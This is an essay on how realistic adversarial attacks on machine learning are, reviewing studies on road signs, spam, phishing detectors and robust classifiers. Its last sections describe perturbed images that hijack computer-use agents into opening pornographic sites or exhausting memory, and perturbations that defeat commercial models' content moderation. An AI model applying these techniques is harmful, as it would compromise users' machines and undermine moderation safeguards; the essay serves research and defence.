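Spammers, malware authors and people who illegally stream boxing matches all profit when software mislabels what they send. The road-sign scenario is a weaker security argument because nobody makes money when a car runs a stop sign, so the attacker would have to want the crash itself.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed attacks described as "real-world", mostly from a list kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. In some cases, the model's error would not have given a real attacker what they wanted. In others, academics had attacked a realistic or even a live system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it.

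One can reply that a saboteur doesn't need a profit, and that a single saboteur is enough if the harm is severe. The road-sign scenario then remains plausible, but only if a saboteur would choose stickers.

### Easier ways to the same end

Gilmer and colleagues considered what someone who wanted cars to crash at a junction would do. Designing misleading stickers takes effort and expertise, and the stickers may not work on the car's own software. Knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it takes neither, and then no car can read it in any light or from any angle. Signs already blow down in the wind, and some junctions lack a sign they should have. A self-driving car therefore has to cope with a stop sign it cannot see, and that ability also limits the harm that stickers can do.

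The comparison somewhat understates the threat from stickers. A fallen sign endangers every driver and someone will soon put it back up, while a sign that still looks right to people could mislead cars for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can last longer and is easier to deny. Stickers can also make a car read a speed limit of 85, which a missing sign cannot do, but an attacker who wants that result can put up a convincing fake sign instead.

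Two other common examples involve software whose output people can check. In one, a driver alters a licence plate slightly so that a speed camera misreads it. The driver has some reason to keep the plate looking normal, because police who stop the car for something else may notice it. But people can review the camera's photos, and anyone who gets a ticket by mistake can contest it, so a misreading only leads to a closer look. Drivers do better if they make the plate unreadable to people as well, for instance with fake mud.

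A fraudster could also alter a cheque so that the bank's software reads a larger amount than the one written on it. But a teller who compares the image of the cheque with the payment will see the mismatch, and the bank will reverse the payment sooner. An old-fashioned forgery may work better because the written amount matches the payment. Similarly, an intruder who has to pass both a camera and a guard would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which fools both, to printed glasses that fool only the camera.

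In these three cases, a change that deceives only the software puts the attacker at a disadvantage, because a person may check the result. The perturbed claim photo is an exception, because an adjuster who inspects the car finds the damage the photo shows.

### What attackers do in practice

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of computed attacks outside the laboratory. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found tricks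 known for decades. NIST's taxonomy takes its cropped, masked and blurred pages from this study.

They also described Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The top layers, which do not always use machine learning, stop large-scale attacks, including attempts to send many trial queries. Deep learning is most useful in the bottom layer, which few events reach. The system delays its response, so a spammer may not learn which layer caught them, or even that a model was involved. Such a spammer has neither a gradient nor the steady feedback that query-based attacks need.

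Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

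Practitioners also report few such attacks. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning, mostly in the US and Europe, recruited through the researchers' own contacts and online communities. Twenty-four respondents (17.3%) said that they had seen someone circumvent their AI systems, but only five of them described an attack on machine learning itself. The others reported data breaches or ordinary security problems, or gave answers too vague to classify.

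Three of the five were evasion attacks. In one, job seekers sent spam to improve their chances. The other two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. The remaining two attacks involved training data. In one of these, workers who felt threatened by automation sabotaged the labelling.

Respondents who thought evasion irrelevant to them most often said that an attacker could not reach their model's input data (11 answers) or that the threat did not apply to their use of the model (10). Seven doubted that anyone would have a motive to attack. The questionnaire also included a made-up attack, which respondents rated as significantly less relevant than the real ones, so they were not just agreeing with everything.

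For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that practitioners lacked the tools to detect, prevent or respond to attacks on their models. The sample was not random, and respondents could report only what they had noticed. Small computed changes are hard to detect even for those who look for them. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients, but add that "we cannot prove it (yet)".

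More recent work repeats the finding but adds little to it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese as saying that there is no concrete evidence that real attackers use gradients to evade network intrusion detectors. It also states that outsiders can neither see such a detector's gradients nor easily query it. On the available evidence, attackers do alter inputs, but they rely on simple tricks and domain knowledge.

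### Errors that need no alteration

Some attackers do not need to change an input at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test-set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to it, because each made some errors on unaltered test images. Many defences make more of these errors than an undefended model, so they are easier to attack this way.

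As of 2026, the leading robust classifier on CIFAR-10 gets 93.6% of unaltered photos right, and the best ordinary one gets 99.5% right. An attacker who submits random photos therefore needs about 16 tries on average to find an error in the robust classifier, and about 200 in the ordinary one.

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, calculated what happens when an attacker finds one error and repeats it. Suppose that a classifier gets 2% of photos wrong and the attacker can submit 10,000. The attacker finds a mistake after 50 tries on average and submits the same photo another 9,950 times, so the classifier gets 99.51% of the submissions wrong. To keep this figure to 5%, the classifier would have to make its first mistake after about 9,500 photos, which requires an error rate of roughly one in 10,000. For many tasks that is probably impossible, because some inputs have no certain answer.

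Goodfellow wrote the paper with Gilmer and three others, but took a different view of what follows from such attacks. The paper's general position is that researchers should assume a defence makes a system less secure if it increases ordinary test error, and that a classifier that errs on a larger share of possible inputs should only be easier to attack. In a separate passage, Goodfellow argues that the volume of errors usually doesn't matter for security. He considers it more important whether errors are easy to find, shared by many models and reliably repeatable. The fast gradient sign method produces one image for each starting photo, a tiny share of all possible images. But that image fools most undefended models with high probability, and an attacker who has the gradient can compute it directly.

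The security argument is a good reason to study computed perturbations, since they are among the easiest errors to find and repeat. It is a weaker reason to rely on the usual defences. Goodfellow wrote in 2019 that adversarial training does not protect against repetition, because the trained model always gives the same answer to the same input. Goodfellow suggested models that keep changing after release, as a direction for research rather than a finished defence.

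Repeated attempts are more dangerous when the attacker risks little by failing. Someone who uploads deepfakes from anonymous accounts can try many at no risk and needs only one that the detector accepts. An intruder who tries to fool face recognition at a guarded door with patterned glasses risks arrest on every attempt. A low error rate deters the intruder, unless they can buy the same system and practise at home.

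### Whether the change has to be small

Gilmer and colleagues found several attackers who would benefit from making a change less noticeable, but none who would need to make it undetectable. An attacker who fails with an invisible change can make a visible one or start from a different input. Malware authors, for example, can encrypt the harmful part of a program and vary the code that unlocks it. They have no reason to keep the result similar to a randomly chosen older program. A defence that blocks only small changes therefore leaves these attackers with most of their options.

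The best reply is that an attacker's preference for small changes can matter as much as a need for them. If subtle attacks last longer, blocking them leaves attackers with shorter-lived ones. This gives developers some reason to care about small changes, but less reason to make robustness to them the main measure of security.

Even if an attacker did need a change that people wouldn't notice, a norm would poorly describe which changes qualify, because people overlook some changes with a large norm and notice some with a small one.

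### What a defence within the budget would stop

Gilmer and colleagues tried a different kind of change on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained, which nobody had yet broken within its L-infinity budget. To imitate someone who posts a prohibited picture of another person and needs only to keep its content recognisable, they changed the background of each digit without touching the strokes or the pixels near them. The network got every altered digit wrong. They also drew a line across the digits in a random direction, which needed no knowledge of the model and found an error after a median of six queries.

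Because adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, its value depends on how often attackers turn up. Let p be the share of inputs that come from an attacker who stays within 8/255. The leading robust CIFAR-10 classifier gets 75.28% of attacked photos right, and we can assume that the best ordinary one gets none right. The robust classifier then makes fewer errors overall if

93.6(1 − p) + 75.28p > 99.5(1 − p),

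which holds when p is above about 7.3%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for an earlier defence, with a threshold of 7.1%. These figures treat all errors as equally costly. If an error that an attacker chose does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the robust classifier is worth using at a much lower share of attacks. But if the attacker leaves the budget, the 75.28% no longer applies.

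Often a developer can protect the whole system without making the classifier robust. Apple's face unlock uses a depth map and a heat map as well as a photo. A voice assistant can notify its owner whenever it receives a command. Companies often assume that a determined malware author can fool their classifiers, and use the classifiers to catch known families of malware or to pass files to the right expert.

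Resistance to small changes still matters to a developer who wants the classifier itself to withstand all changes that preserve a picture's content. These include invisible changes, so a classifier that fails on them falls short of that goal. Passing small-perturbation tests is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and the results on digits show that it may tell us little about resistance to other content-preserving changes.

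### Reasons that do not depend on an attacker

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the norm budget as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate and whose solution might carry over to harder problems. Its main convenience is that a change too small to alter what a photo shows leaves the correct label unchanged, so testers can check the model on any altered image within the budget without having anyone label it. Outside the budget, someone usually has to look at each image. The convenience disappears at larger budgets, where some permitted changes alter the true label.

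By 2018, solutions had not carried over as hoped. Gilmer and colleagues observed that the best defences essentially trained on the test metric itself and did not seem to generalise to other threat models. They also noted Goodfellow's view that work on small perturbations can be useful basic research if it reveals something fundamental about deep networks, and may later become relevant to security.

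Small perturbations are also useful for worst-case testing, which finds errors that ordinary tests miss. This helps developers even if no attacker exists, so *Adversarial Examples* recommends that they try to fool their own models.

Studying small perturbations can also help explain how models generalise. For one artificial dataset whose inputs each contain many values, Gilmer and others had proved a tight link between a model's ordinary test error and the distance from a typical input to the nearest mistake. An adversary could reliably find errors even when the model got fewer than one in 100 million test inputs wrong. The networks trained on this dataset were already about as robust, in Euclidean distance, as their error rates allowed, so they could become more robust only by making fewer errors. The proof does not cover real images.

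Gilmer and colleagues recommended that researchers either present work on small perturbations as a contribution to machine learning or start from a realistic attacker. They praised earlier spam research that started from a trick spammers were using, deliberately misspelling telltale words, and built a filter to withstand it. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post about their paper, suggests that so many people chose small perturbations instead because one short equation defines the problem, the work requires no expertise in a particular field, and the results are funny.

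### Images that steer assistants and agents

Since 2018, AI agents that operate a computer for a user have created a scenario closer to the missing case. They take screenshots, decide what to do next, and send mouse clicks and keystrokes. An attacker can post an image online, wait for an agent to see it, and gain if the agent does what the image makes it do. The user is innocent and might notice something odd.

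In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) tested this in a Windows test environment. They altered images within a small L-infinity budget and placed them in a desktop background or a social media post, where they covered about a seventh of the screen. The images were meant to make the agent either use up the computer's memory or open a pornographic website.

Some of the images worked on user requests and screen layouts that the researchers had not used to make them. They succeeded every time when the agent's model always produced its most likely output, and in 75% to 90% of attempts when it sampled its output more randomly. With a different program for reading the screen, they succeeded in 24% to 98% of attempts. If the agent first had to find its way to the social media site, they succeeded in 38% to 67% of attempts on unfamiliar screens.

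All this required full access to the agent's model, one of the openly available Llama 3.2 models. Aichberger and colleagues also made an image that worked on three models from this family but failed on a fourth that they had not used to make it. They argue that even a success rate of one in a million would compromise hundreds of computers if agents became as popular as chatbots. That is true only if the attack's failures are scattered at random, because an image that works on only one model compromises nearly everyone who uses that model and nobody else.

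*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which changing under 5% of a web page's pixels misled web-browsing agents 67% of the time. According to Aichberger and colleagues, the images in that study influenced the agents' actions indirectly, by misleading the program that described pictures to them.

Attacks on commercial models, which outsiders cannot inspect, have improved quickly. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used only public models to alter pictures, then asked ten leading commercial models to describe the altered pictures. With a budget of 16/255, the descriptions matched a picture the attackers had chosen 77% of the time on average, compared with 36% and 44% for two attacks from 2025. On six of the models, the rate was 81% at this budget and 48% at 8/255. Letting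 a model reason for longer did not reliably protect it. The attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 more often at high reasoning effort (70%) than without reasoning (64%).

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports examples from ordinary browser interfaces, in which GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described a picture of a pizza in terms of elephants. The examples were selected, so they show that such errors can reach ordinary users but not how often they do.

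Making a model describe an image wrongly is far from making it take a harmful action. Aichberger and colleagues hijacked agents, but they knew the internals of the models those agents ran on. The commercial models that Nie and colleagues studied only described pictures or answered questions about them. To take over a commercial agent with a small perturbation, an outsider would have to combine the two results. None of these studies does so, and none reports an attack on a real user.

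Content moderation may be the more immediate use. Nie and colleagues asked models whether pictures contained illegal activity, violence or sexual or shocking content. Altering the pictures cut GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76% to 9% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 66% to 1%. There are real people who post prohibited pictures, and they gain from such errors. But they don't need small changes, because their audience will put up with visible ones as long as the content is recognisable. The test also covered only the models, not a complete moderation system, which might include user reports and account bans.

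The agent scenario meets more of the five premises than the stop sign does. An attacker can gain from it, and altering an image may be a good route because, as Aichberger and colleagues point out, filters are getting better at catching written instructions to an agent. The image should also not look suspicious. But the user never sees the original, so the attacker can choose any picture that looks ordinary, even one with a strange but plausible pattern. Gilmer and colleagues call this a non-suspicious input, and a small L-infinity change is only one convenient way to produce it. Some of the defences that Aichberger and colleagues suggest lie outside the vision model, such as a separate checker that compares the agent's next action with the user's request and never sees the screenshot.

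Progress may be harder to measure on these systems than on image classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the field made slow progress even on small perturbations, where the rules were clear, and that problems with language models are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label is wrong. To judge attacks on models that answer in words, Nie and colleagues, like Li, Xu and colleagues, had to rely on similarity scores from a second model.
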